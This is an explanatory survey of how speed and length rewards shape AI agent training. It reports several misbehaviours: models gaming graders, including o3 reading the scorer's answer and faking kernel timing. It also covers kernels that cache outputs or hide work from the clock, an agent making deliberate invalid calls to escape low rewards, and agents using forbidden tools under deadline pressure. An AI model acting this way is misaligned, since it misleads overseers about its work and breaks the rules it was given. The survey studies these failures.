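Whether a very small length penalty acts only as a tiebreaker depends on how training turns rewards into updates. After subtracting a group's average reward from each attempt's reward, many systems also divide the result by the group's standard deviation. This division, called normalization, puts every group on the same scale.

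Suppose four attempts are all correct and lose between 0 and 0.03 for length. Their average reward is 0.985 and the standard deviation is about 0.011.

| Reward | Reward minus the average | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | +0.015 | +1.34 |
| 0.99 | +0.005 | +0.45 |
| 0.98 | -0.005 | -0.45 |
| 0.97 | -0.015 | -1.34 |

Since all four attempts are correct, length alone determines the update, and training pushes against the longest attempt as hard as it might push against a wrong answer. Making the penalty ten times smaller doesn't help, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. Rewards of 1.000, 0.999, 0.998 and 0.997 give exactly the same normalized scores.

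Arora and Zanette show more generally that if every response to a problem is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1, the shortest response gets a normalized score of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, whatever the value of $\alpha$. When they tried normalization in training, responses shortened quickly and accuracy dropped sharply. Their main method therefore leaves out the division and compares each reward with the average of the others. With this method, the shortest attempt in the table would score +0.02 and the longest -0.02.

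Cursor also leaves out the division, for the same reason. It warns that normalization gives small differences in behavior far too much weight when every attempt in a group is equally correct.

This matters for hidden defects because "equally correct" means only that the grader accepted all the attempts. If one agent tests its program on an unusual input and another doesn't, both may pass, and the agent that skipped the test will usually have the shorter rollout. Normalization magnifies that slight advantage, so training strongly rewards skipping the test.

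FrogNano does use normalization, but Kim and colleagues first discard any group whose attempts all passed or all failed. They apply this filter to the raw test results, before subtracting the length penalty. If they filtered on the final rewards instead, the penalty would make the four attempts in the table differ, and the group would be kept.

In the groups that remain, at least one attempt has failed, which makes the standard deviation much larger. If the last attempt in the table had failed, the rewards would be 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0, and the normalized scores would be about +0.60, +0.58, +0.55 and -1.73. The gap between rewards of 1.00 and 0.98 would be 0.05, compared with 1.79 when all four attempts were correct. Length still affects the score slightly, but far less than success does. With the eight attempts per task that FrogNano used, normalization can magnify a small length difference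 by a factor of only about three.

The filter can reverse the result of the earlier example, in which skipping the check scored 0.97 on average and running it scored 0.94, because the grader caught a failure in only 3% of unchecked attempts. Suppose four attempts in a group of eight run the check. In 89% of groups, the grader catches no failure, so all eight attempts pass and the filter discards the group. In most of the remaining groups, one unchecked attempt fails, so the unchecked attempts average 0.75, against 0.94 for the checked ones. Training therefore favors the check.

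This protection works only when skipped checks are the main reason that attempts fail. If half the attempts fail for an unrelated reason, nearly every group contains both successes and failures and passes the filter, and shorter attempts regain their advantage. Kim and colleagues chose tasks that their agent solved about half the time. At that rate, all eight attempts have the same result in fewer than 1% of groups, so the filter rarely discards anything.

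### How much effort the rewards saved

Other developers have disclosed less about their methods. Kimi K2.5, which Cursor used as the starting point for Composer 2, was trained in alternating phases with and without a token budget. Prompting Guide, an educational website, reports that this cut the model's output by 25% to 30% with "negligible impact on performance".

The following table compares the savings. The MATH and AIME rows use mathematics problems, and AIME's are harder. The middle rows use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests.

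| Source | What changed | Tokens per task | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | Length factor with $\alpha=0.1$, MATH | 4,000 to 2,800 | Accuracy fell by 1% |
| Arora and Zanette | Length factor with $\alpha=0.2$, AIME | 14,000 to 9,000 | Accuracy fell by 2% |
| Kim and colleagues | First training round with the penalty | 16,300 to 13,200 | Share solved rose from 53% to 58% |
| MiniMax | M2.1 model to M2.5 model | 3.72 million to 3.52 million | M2.5 solved 80.2% |
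| Prompting Guide | Alternating token budgets in Kimi K2.5 | 25% to 30% fewer | Little change |

The mathematics results are the clearest because Arora and Zanette trained the same models with several values of $\alpha$, including zero. Training shortened responses on both MATH and AIME even with $\alpha$ at zero, so the penalty explains only part of the saving. Compared with training without a penalty, setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 saved 22% of tokens on AIME and 77% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. The model mostly cut tokens on problems that needed fewer, such as "How much is 1+1?", which it took more than a page to answer before this training.

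Accuracy fell most at 0.4, the highest penalty Arora and Zanette tried. They think the responses shortened too quickly for the model to adapt. The smaller losses are harder to interpret because AIME has only 30 questions. The model tried each one ten times, so a 2% drop means about six more wrong answers out of 300.

FrogNano's improvement in both length and success is encouraging, but the penalty wasn't the only change. Each round of training also used new tasks matched to the agent's current ability, which should raise its success rate anyway. Kim and colleagues also plotted training with and without the penalty, and report that it limited token growth without noticeably harming performance.

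Output then rose to 14,700 tokens in the fourth round and 19,300 in the fifth, more than before the penalty began. By then the agent was training on harder tasks with more room to work, and it solved about 62% of the problems. A small length penalty doesn't stop an agent from using more tokens when they help it succeed.

Cursor doesn't report how many tokens its penalty saved. Composer 2 used roughly as many tokens as other models on Cursor's own benchmark. It cost less per task than the larger models it competed with, but Cursor attributes such differences partly to model size. These results show that a developer can train a strong coding agent with a length penalty, but not how much the penalty contributed.

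In mathematics, the final answer is nearly everything the user wanted, so accuracy is a good measure of quality. Tests of a program, however, cover only part of what it does, and Kim and colleagues warn that a change can pass them and still be incorrect or insecure. Their figures are therefore more like Kentucky's tests of new asphalt than a record of how a road wore over ten years.

### Tokens, steps and minutes

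MiniMax's M2.5 used 5% fewer tokens than its predecessor on SWE-bench Verified, but its average running time fell by 27%, from 31.3 minutes to 22.8. MiniMax gives several reasons, including better planning, faster token generation and more parallel tool calls, in which the agent sends several requests to its tools at once. The company also reports that M2.5 took about 20% fewer rounds on search and other tasks. The speed reward may have encouraged some of this, but a faster server would have cut the running time without changing the agent's behavior.

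Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that two rollouts can use similar numbers of tokens but take very different amounts of time if one makes every tool call in sequence. An agent that needs three web pages that each take ten seconds to load waits 30 seconds if it requests them one by one and ten seconds if it requests them together.

Parallel work can also save time while using more tokens. *Parason* (2026), a study of models that split their reasoning into branches, measures delay by the number of tokens on the longest path. If a problem has three independent parts that take 2,000 tokens each, working through them in order takes 6,000 tokens, or a minute at 100 tokens a second. If the model works on all three at once and each branch needs 300 more tokens to coordinate with the others, the total rises to 6,900, but the longest path is only 2,300 tokens, which takes 23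 seconds. Replacing a token penalty with a time reward would therefore change which method is favored, from the sequential one to the parallel one.

*Parason* also rewards branches that make separate attempts at the same problem, which uses more tokens but improves accuracy. These attempts add little delay if they run at the same time. An agent with a time reward can therefore have a second copy review its work while the first continues, with little added delay, much as a contractor can hire another crew instead of lengthening shifts. With a token penalty, that review is penalized as much as any other work of the same length.

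Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 smaller agents in parallel on one task, with up to 1,500 tool calls. Its developer says this makes the work up to 4.5 times faster than with a single agent.

Sometimes parallel work saves both time and tokens. *W&D* (2026), a study of research agents, explains that sending tool calls together reduces the number of turns as well as the waiting time. At each turn, the model has to process the conversation so far. If the conversation is 20,000 tokens long, running five searches on separate turns means processing at least 100,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 for running them all on one turn. This repeated processing probably explains why MiniMax counts millions of tokens per task, while Kim and colleagues, who count only what the agent writes, count thousands.

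Whether an agent learns to work in parallel may depend on what its reward measures. Cursor's penalty includes the number of turns, and Cursor credits length penalties with teaching its model to make several tool calls at once. FrogNano's length penalty counts only the tokens the agent writes, so combining calls barely reduces the penalty. In the training round that introduced it, the agent wrote fewer tokens than before but took more steps, an average of 33.7 instead of 30.2. By the end of training, only 1.71% of its tool use was parallel.

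Kim and colleagues don't show that the penalty caused this decline, but they reversed it by training the agent further on examples from an earlier version that had used parallel calls more often. The parallel share rose to 17.7%, and the average number of steps fell from 53.5 to 36.6. The share of problems the agent solved fell slightly, from 61.5% to 59.6%.

The unit of measurement also determines which checks lower the reward most. Suppose an agent has written 8,000 tokens and can either run a set of tests or reason through its solution again. The tests take ten minutes but only 50 tokens to start. The reasoning takes 3,000 tokens, or 30 seconds at 100 tokens a second. With the same illustrative settings as before, FrogNano's formula deducts less than 0.001 for the tests and 0.03 for the reasoning. MiniMax's deducts 0.05 for the tests and less than 0.003 for the reasoning. A token penalty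 therefore encourages the agent to think less about its work, while a time reward encourages it to avoid slow tests.

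## What agents skip or avoid when effort is penalised

An agent can earn a speed reward by planning better or by dropping work that the grader doesn't score. To find out which it does, researchers have to train the same model on the same tasks with and without the speed reward. Several groups have done this, mostly with small models and mathematics problems, and one used an agent that calls tools.

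### Guessing before looking

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a small model to find security weaknesses. The agent starts with a limited account on a deliberately misconfigured test computer and has to gain administrator access within 20 rounds. A round is one call to the model plus any tool calls it makes. The agent receives a reward of 1 for success and -1 for failure. The researchers trained four versions from the same starting point. One had only this reward, and the three others added a bonus for using fewer rounds, a bonus for lower cost, or both. Only successful attempts could earn the bonuses.

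The researchers tested each version every 100 training steps, giving it 100 attempts on computers whose details had not appeared in training. The table compares each version's best result with its result at the end of training.

| Reward | Solved within 5 rounds, at its best | Solved within 20 rounds, at its best | Solved within 20 rounds, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 50% | 88% | 83% |
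| Round bonus | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| Cost bonus | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| Both bonuses | 63% | 87% | 79% |

At its best, the agent with the round bonus was much faster than the one without it and just as successful. By the end of training, though, the round bonus had lowered success by 8 percentage points, from 83% to 75% without the cost bonus and from 87% to 79% with it. Success on the training computers stayed high throughout. Normann and colleagues think the agents had learned a shortcut. With the round bonus, they often acted on a familiar guess in the first round, before gathering any evidence about the computer. Such guesses tend to work on computers like those in training and fail on others.

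The bonus can favor guessing even though failures never receive it. It equals 1 minus the fraction of the 20 rounds used, so a guess that works in round 2 earns 1.9 in total, and an investigation that succeeds in round 10 earns 1.5. If a wrong guess leads to failure and investigating always works, guessing scores higher on average if it works more than 86% of the time. The cost bonus is worth at most 0.1. If the agent instead received a cost bonus of 0.09 for the guess and 0.05 for the investigation, guessing would have to work more than about 98% of the time.

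The two bonuses also measure different things. The cost bonus adds up the seconds that the model and its tools take, and reaches zero at 540 seconds. A five-second look at the computer's settings uses a whole round, so it lowers the round bonus by 0.05 but the cost bonus by less than 0.001. Most of that gap comes from the cost bonus being smaller, but even if the two were the same size, the cost bonus would fall by only 0.009. An agent can also send several guesses in one round without losing any more of the round bonus, while the cost bonus counts the time each guess takes. Measuring time therefore discourages quick checks less than counting rounds does, but the experiment changed the measure and the size of the bonus together, so it can't show which mattered more.

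The 8-point drops are suggestive but not conclusive. Each could easily be chance (p is about 0.16 and 0.13). Combined, there were 154 successes out of 200 with the round bonus and 170 out of 200 without it. The p-value for that difference is about 0.04, but this ignores random variation between training runs. All four versions also got worse after their peak, so the round bonus was not the only cause. The researchers chose the version with the cost bonus from step 300. It solved 93.3% of attempts on a separate benchmark, up from 79.2% before reinforcement learning, so a small speed reward didn't prevent a large improvement.

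### Side effects in Cursor's training

Besides the long reasoning in code comments, Cursor saw Composer 2 start using only the terminal. Cursor gives both as examples of behavior it watches for in training and sometimes corrects with extra rewards. It does not attribute either to the length penalty.

The penalty could have contributed to both. Reasoning in a comment probably counts as part of a tool call rather than as thinking, so moving it there would reduce the penalty if the formula gives thinking tokens more weight. A single terminal command can also replace several tool calls. But Cursor hasn't published the weights or compared training with and without the penalty, and a model might use the terminal more just because it can do almost anything.

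The company has given more detail about its live training, which turns users' reactions to Composer into rewards and can produce a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two ways the model avoided low scores. At first, the system discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Suppose success earned 1, failure earned -1, and the model had a 30% chance of solving a task. Trying would earn -0.4 on average, while an invalid call would remove the example and earn nothing. The model learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it would probably fail. The developers fixed this by counting those calls as bad examples.

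The second problem was that the model began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Clarifying an ambiguous request is useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged excessive questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The developers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

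Both problems resemble what happens when failed attempts can earn a speed reward, because in each case an agent scores better by avoiding the task than by trying and failing. However, neither problem came from a speed reward.

### Reasoning that becomes too short

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models on mathematics, and one of them on programming as well. They controlled output length in several ways, including Arora and Zanette's, and varied the strength of each. In many comparisons, accuracy rose with average output length, peaked at a middle length, then leveled off or fell. When the researchers gave every version of one model the same 576 hours of processor time, those with strong penalties still did worse, so the lower accuracy of the models with the shortest output wasn't simply due to less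 training.

To see why, Nohara and colleagues put each question to a model 16 or 64 times and looked at its most common answer. Scatter is the share of attempts that gave any other answer, so if 40 of 64 attempts agree, it is 37.5%. In three of the four cases they examine most closely, scatter was high for both the shortest and the longest output. With very short reasoning, no answer clearly dominated, and the most common one was more often wrong. With very long reasoning, the most common answer was right more often, but individual attempts increasingly differed from it. Both kinds of scatter matter because someone who asks an agent to do a job once gets a single attempt.

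On AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics tests, accuracy never peaked for two of the three models. As output got longer, it rose from 27.4% to 35.6% for one and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the other. A length that is long enough for easy problems can therefore be too short for hard ones. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) also gives a mismatch between the penalty and the problem's difficulty as one reason that simply adding a length penalty often lowers performance.

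*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) compared three penalty strengths and found that the stronger ones lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. Early in training, shorter answers were more likely to be correct, so the model's answers could become both shorter and more accurate. That link weakened as training continued, and the penalty began to remove useful reasoning. Contractors in California seem to have done something similar, first cutting spare time and then speeding up the work itself.

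### Collapse when wrong answers are penalized too

Length and accuracy sometimes fall sharply together, which researchers call collapse. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics with a length penalty on every answer, right or wrong. After 400 steps, its output had dropped from 5,553 tokens to 3,279, but its accuracy on a set of 500 problems had slipped only from 88.8% to 86.8%. By step 1,200, its output was down to 561 tokens and its accuracy to 68.0%, and its score on AIME 2025 had fallen from 30% to zero.

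Lee and colleagues blame the way group scoring treats wrong answers. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, their scores differ only because of length, and normalization magnifies the penalty just as it does when every attempt succeeds. This happens in 2.8% of groups on a problem that the model solves 20% of the time. In groups with some correct answers, the penalty pushes wrong answers to be shorter more weakly but constantly. Normalized scores in a group of 16 can't exceed 3.75, so Lee and colleagues are wrong to argue that the push can grow without limit as the lengths become more similar.

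Accuracy can also fall simply because the reward makes brevity worth more than correctness. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) gave a small model a reward of 1 for each correct answer to a school-level problem and subtracted 0.005 for each token, whether or not the answer was correct. Over 50 training steps, the average response fell from 78.4 tokens to 29.4 and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Yet the average reward rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because shorter responses reduced the penalty by 0.245, while lower accuracy reduced the reward for correct answers by only 0.183.

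The same arithmetic doesn't explain the collapse that Lee and colleagues saw. On their test problems, the model's average reward would have fallen from about 0.75 at step 400 to about 0.66 at step 1,200. The model had become worse even when measured by the penalized reward, which fits their view that the training method itself caused the collapse.

Success gating makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. Lee and colleagues trained the model twice with a length bonus only for correct answers, varying just the random starting conditions. One run ended at 84.4% accuracy with 2,255 tokens, while the other collapsed to 59.6% with 591 tokens. They also report collapse in three runs that added a small length penalty for wrong answers. Those runs are weak evidence because the printed formula gives longer wrong answers more reward, the opposite of what the text describes.

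A penalty on wrong answers doesn't have to push all of them to be shorter. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) applies the penalty only as an answer approaches the maximum length, so a wrong answer that ends well before the limit gains nothing from being shorter.

Reasoning can also shrink without any length penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model rewarded only for its final answers ended up writing almost no reasoning. A developer who sees reasoning shrink therefore can't assume that a speed reward caused it.

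### When shorter reasoning does no harm

Lee and colleagues then designed a reward that avoided collapse in their tests. It gives a length bonus only for correct answers and eases the pressure to be brief when accuracy drops. The model's output fell by 62%, to 2,134 tokens, while its accuracy barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.4%. On the easiest problems, its output fell from 2,814 tokens to 603 with no loss of accuracy. On the hardest, it used about half as many tokens, and its accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. That is only five more wrong answers out of 134, so it could be chance, but too little reasoning should also do the most damage on hard problems.

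Some models became more accurate as they wrote less. On AIME 2024, one of the models that Nohara and colleagues trained scored 24.7% using about 6,600 tokens with a length penalty, compared with 19.5% using more than 12,000 tokens without one. In *ExpThink* (2026), training a model to reason more briefly raised its accuracy from 50.3% to 52.3% and cut the number of reasoning steps from 218 to 81.

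Jackson and colleagues report a similar result from real use, where live training reduced Composer 1.5's response time by 10.3%. Users also kept more of its edits, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the reward favored speed, so the result shows only that a coding agent can become faster and more useful at the same time.

Much of what these models wrote was clearly waste, and a carefully designed speed reward can remove a good deal of it. But most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and it doesn't show how the same pressure affects checks that the grader can't see.

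### Self-checking, confidence and readability

*ExpThink* also found that words that often mark hesitation or a change of approach, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", became 78.8% less frequent in the reasoning. "Wait" alone fell by 86%. Accuracy rose slightly, so many of these apparent second thoughts can't have helped much.

But counting such words is a poor way to measure careful checking. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models and found that expressions of uncertainty were often unrelated to correctness, or appeared more often with wrong answers. Well-calibrated confidence was among the best signs that an answer was correct. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident.

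No one seems to have measured whether a length penalty makes models better or worse calibrated. This matters because people often use an agent's stated confidence to decide which parts of its work to inspect. If a speed reward led an agent to skip checks without lowering its stated confidence, users would inspect the wrong parts.

Better checking can also save effort. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models only to judge whether solutions were correct. When those models later solved problems themselves, they were about as accurate as models trained to solve problems, but their reasoning was much shorter. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, this is a case where taking care made speed easier to achieve.

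Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, studied how length penalties affect readability. They trained a small model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each sentence had a longer and a shorter correct form, in some cases with and without an optional "that". With no length penalty, some training runs ended up always using the short form and others never used it. With any penalty, every run came to use it almost always, unless the researchers also rewarded the model for staying close to its original way of writing, which made the shift more gradual.

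People tend to include the optional word "that" when the words after it are harder to predict. The trained model dropped it regardless. It did the same in phrases it had not practiced, although the effect spread to only one of four unrelated constructions. Both forms counted as correct, so the change did not affect the task score.

Losing an optional "that" is a minor fault, and Clark and colleagues tested finished sentences rather than reasoning or explanations of code. They suspect that pressure to be brief helps explain why recent AI writing is hard to follow, but they offer the experiment only as a proof of concept. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that wordy reasoning also burdens human readers and makes it harder for weaker models to oversee stronger ones. A moderate length penalty might therefore help reviewers by removing repetition,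 but a severe one might remove words they need.

### Deadlines in the prompt

Some tests put an agent under time pressure by telling it that a deadline is near. They can show whether urgency leads an existing model to break rules, but not what the model would learn from a speed reward, which changes its weights rather than its instructions.

The largest such test is *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025). In each scenario, an agent can complete its task with a safe tool or with a harmful one that its instructions forbid. Both tools are simulated. Up to 12 messages then apply increasing pressure of one of six kinds, including time, money and a shortage of resources. Under time pressure, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. Across 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool an average of 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% with it. The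 rates under pressure ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked whether they were allowed to use the tool, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time.

These averages cover all six kinds of pressure, so they don't measure the effect of a deadline alone. Sehwag and colleagues also programmed the safe tool to fail every time, so an agent could finish the task only by breaking the rule. An agent under pressure had up to 156 turns in which to break it, compared with 12 in the test without pressure. Some of the increase may therefore come from repeated failure and extra turns rather than from the messages.

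Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, describe how a time limit or a cap on steps can leave an agent unable to complete all the required checks, so that it has to skip some or fail the task. In one of their scenarios, the rules forbid flying but the user's deadline can't be met without a flight, so the agent ought to refuse. They report that agents under such pressure tend to break safety rules to finish the task, and that models with stronger reasoning produce more elaborate justifications for doing so.

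Newer models can be much more resistant, at least to other kinds of pressure. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), simulated users pressed agents to make a change without the required verification, for example by claiming authority or asking repeatedly. Two GPT-6 models never made the change in their 960 conversations without valid verification, and still carried out at least 98% of verified requests. A much smaller model, Ministral 3B, gave in 58 times in 672 conversations, mostly to claims of authority. None of these users set a deadline, and refusing was always possible and correct, so the agents had an easier choice than those in PropensityBench.

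## False speed gains and work that only passes the tests

Some coding tasks score an agent on how fast its program runs, not on how fast the agent works. An agent can spend hours writing a program that runs in a millisecond. Similarly, a highway agency could pay for a road that carries faster traffic or for one that opens sooner. Studies of these tasks don't test a length penalty or a bonus for finishing early, but they do show what can happen when a score depends on a clock. An agent can raise its score by making the program faster or by falsifying the measured time.

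### Kernels that only looked fast

Much of this research uses GPU kernels, small programs that run calculations on the graphics chips used for AI. KernelBench, a standard test, has 250 problems. In each one, the AI has to write a faster replacement for a working program that uses PyTorch, a popular AI library. The grader runs both programs on random inputs and checks that their outputs match within a tolerance. It then calculates the speedup by dividing the original's running time by the replacement's, so a speedup of 2 means the replacement takes half as long.

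In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI reported that its AI CUDA Engineer had sped up 186 of the 250 problems by a median of 1.52 times. The system used existing language models to write kernels and repeatedly improve the best ones. The company also advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times, but a Twitter user looked at some of the kernels and found they were bogus, according to Import AI (2025). In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company admitted that its system had found a memory exploit that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. It apologized and began revising its results. Its follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), includes kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

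Choosing the fastest of many kernels raises the chance of choosing a fake. According to *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), Sakana's archive holds about 30,000 kernels, or roughly 120 for each problem. If only 1% of them were fakes that seemed faster than any genuine kernel, a fake would rank first on about 70% of the problems. To compare its own kernels fairly with Sakana's, the study reviewed Sakana's fastest kernel for each of 59 problems and moved on to the next fastest if that kernel was a fake or relied on PyTorch to do the work.

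*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning, with the speed of its kernels as the reward, whereas Sakana's system searched for fast kernels without training a model on the scores. A GPU can work through several queues of tasks at once, but KernelBench timed only the main queue. The model learned to put its calculations in other queues, so the timer stopped before they had finished. In the initial version, 82 of the 250 kernels (33%) used this trick, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18 times. If that figure is a mean and the other 168 kernels really were about three times as fast as the originals, the 82 must have seemed nearly 50 times as fast on average.

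Li and colleagues stopped the clock only after every queue had finished, and added other safeguards. The final system's mean speedup was 3.12 and its median was 1.42. A few very large gains raise the mean, and at least some of them are real. For example, one problem is to multiply a diagonal matrix, whose off-diagonal entries are all zero, by another matrix. The trained model's kernel skipped the multiplications by zero and ran 64 times faster. A huge speedup is therefore a reason to check the code, but it doesn't prove that the model cheated.

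The model also learned to shrink the problem it was supposed to solve and to return saved results from earlier runs. Users on GitHub, a code-sharing site, discovered that it also returned an object that calculated the answer only when the grader checked it, after timing had ended.

Agents cheat in similar ways without being trained on the task. In *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA researchers ran optimizing agents on 235 problems and flagged 14.5% of the submissions for reward hacking. Some agents replaced the function that measured time. One kernel did the calculation on its first run, leaving the right answer in memory, and did nothing during the timed repeats. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents reported speedups of more than 1,000 times from kernels that could return stored outputs after the first run.

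A kernel can even pass by accident. KernelBench accepts an output if it is within a fixed distance of the right answer (0.01 for calculations with 16-bit numbers). If every number in the right answer is smaller than that, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) found two kernels that passed this way, although nobody had trained or pushed the model to make them faster. A speed reward would favor such kernels, but these two passed only because of how the grader checks answers.

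### Cheating in METR's tests

METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, found some of the most blatant cases. In one, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR asked OpenAI's o3 model for a fast kernel. The model wrote a program that searched the grader's running code for the correct answer and returned it. The program also disabled the command that makes the clock wait for the GPU to finish, so it seemed to take almost no time.

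The model o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one collection of software tasks, but in every run on one task from a set about AI research. METR suggests that the difference may be partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program on the research tasks.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. On a task called Optimize LLM Foundry, METR ran o3 20 times with the original instructions and 20 times with each of four additions to them, and counted how often it began by planning to cheat. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints the results. The rate was 80% with the original instructions, 80% when they included "Please do not cheat", and 95% when they asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended. No wording brought the rate below 70%, though with so few attempts, the differences between wordings could be chance.

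o3 was never trained on these scores, so the tests can't show that rewarding fast programs taught it to cheat. METR thinks o3 learned to cheat from rewards earlier in its training, but the tests don't show whether any of those rewards favored speed.

METR also gave its tasks to people and paid them more for better scores. It knows of only one person who cheated the way the models did. A few people started their clocks late, which is an easier way to cheat and wasn't available to the models. Like the contractors on California's early A+B contracts who bid one day, they improved their scores without working faster.

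### Small gains that are safe to collect

A reward for fast programs can also teach a model to avoid difficult improvements. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, trained models with the reward

$$R = C + C \times \min\!\left(\frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}},\,3\right),$$

where $C$ is 1 if the kernel is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the fraction is the speedup. The reward is success-gated, and the cap of 3 limits how much a faulty time measurement can earn.

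Suppose a model changes one trivial step and leaves the rest of the program to PyTorch. The kernel is correct and about as fast as the original, so it earns a reward of 2. A thorough rewrite that runs 1.5 times as fast earns 2.5 if it is correct and nothing if it contains a mistake. The rewrite has the higher average reward only if it works more than 80% of the time.

Liu and colleagues saw this pattern in training. The share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the original kept rising, while the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast leveled off after about 100 steps. They call this "lazy optimization". The kernels work, so this isn't cheating, but the developer gains little by rewarding them, much as an agency gains little by paying bonuses for meeting easy target dates.

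Some of the models cheated, for example by writing a kernel that the program never used. But models can also cheat without a reward for speed. AutoTriton, an earlier model, was trained only for correctness, and Liu and colleagues found similar hacks in about 10% of the code it wrote for KernelBench's single-operation problems.

### Faster than what?

A kernel can also look fast because the original program is unnecessarily slow. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, taking each one's fastest correct kernel from five attempts at each problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, had an average speedup of 1.43 under the usual rules but 0.88 after two corrections, meaning its kernels took about 14% longer than PyTorch.

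The larger correction was to the baseline. Recent NVIDIA chips have a faster mode for multiplying matrices that loses very little accuracy and takes one line of code to turn on. KernelBench's original programs didn't use it. On problems that combine several operations, turning it on in those programs cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88. A model that takes advantage of a slow baseline hasn't cheated, and neither has a contractor who finishes before a generous deadline, but in both cases the measured gain overstates how much time the work saved.

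The other correction was a set of hidden tests. KernelBench's usual test inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. One of its problems asks for ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged whenever it had the same dimensions as the test data. The kernel passed with a speedup of 374 times, but it would give wrong answers for negative numbers in inputs of that size. Zhang and colleagues caught such kernels by multiplying the test inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by -1.

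The hidden tests affected 14% of the problems. Some of the failures were ordinary numerical errors rather than shortcuts. After both corrections, 453 kernels from the seven models still beat PyTorch, and an audit of the kernels' code confirmed only four hacks.

Even with these corrections, models can write faster kernels. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch already uses the fast hardware, GPT-5.5's kernels for the multi-operation problems were 1.63 times as fast as the originals. But 28% of its correct kernels in the main test used more memory than the originals, and KernelBench doesn't measure memory use. A faster program that needs too much memory may crash on a larger job. The study didn't train any models, so it can't show whether rewarding speed makes higher memory use more common.

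### Training against a weak grader

Models can exploit a grader even when it doesn't measure speed. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and states which trains go east and which go west. The model has to find a rule that explains the difference. A good answer might be that trains with a red car go east. A model can instead list each train's direction, such as "train 0 goes east", without finding a rule.

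The weaker of the two graders, the extensional verifier, checks only whether the answer gives the right direction for each train in the puzzle, so it accepts both the list and the rule. The stronger one, the isomorphic verifier, renames all the trains and cars, keeps their colors and other features, and tries the answer again. The rule still works, but the list fails because it uses the old names. The list is like the program that passes five date tests by storing five answers.

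Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model for about 500 steps, changing only the grader that supplied the reward. In the copy trained with the weaker grader, the scores from the two graders rose together until about step 250. After that, the weaker grader's score kept rising while the stronger one's leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, with a maximum reward of 10. In the copy trained with the stronger grader, the gap stayed close to zero throughout.

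This is good evidence that a weak grader can by itself cause a model to take shortcuts, because only the grader differed between the two runs. But there was only one run with each grader, on one kind of puzzle, with a fairly small model of 7 billion parameters. Neither run included a speed reward.

The comparison of finished models is less convincing. GPT-5 Nano used shortcuts on 368 of 1,000 puzzles and the larger GPT-5 on four, while models trained without reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers used none. Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to this kind of training. However, two of the three Olmo models trained that way also used no shortcuts, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

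Less thinking does not always lead to more shortcuts. GPT-5 Mini used none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle setting and more than 80 at the highest. But it may have stopped at the lowest setting before finding either a rule or a shortcut, since it solved only 8% of the hardest puzzles there, compared with 44% at the highest. A length penalty in training could have a different effect from lowering the reasoning setting on a finished model, because the penalty would reward any shortcut that saved tokens and passed the grader.

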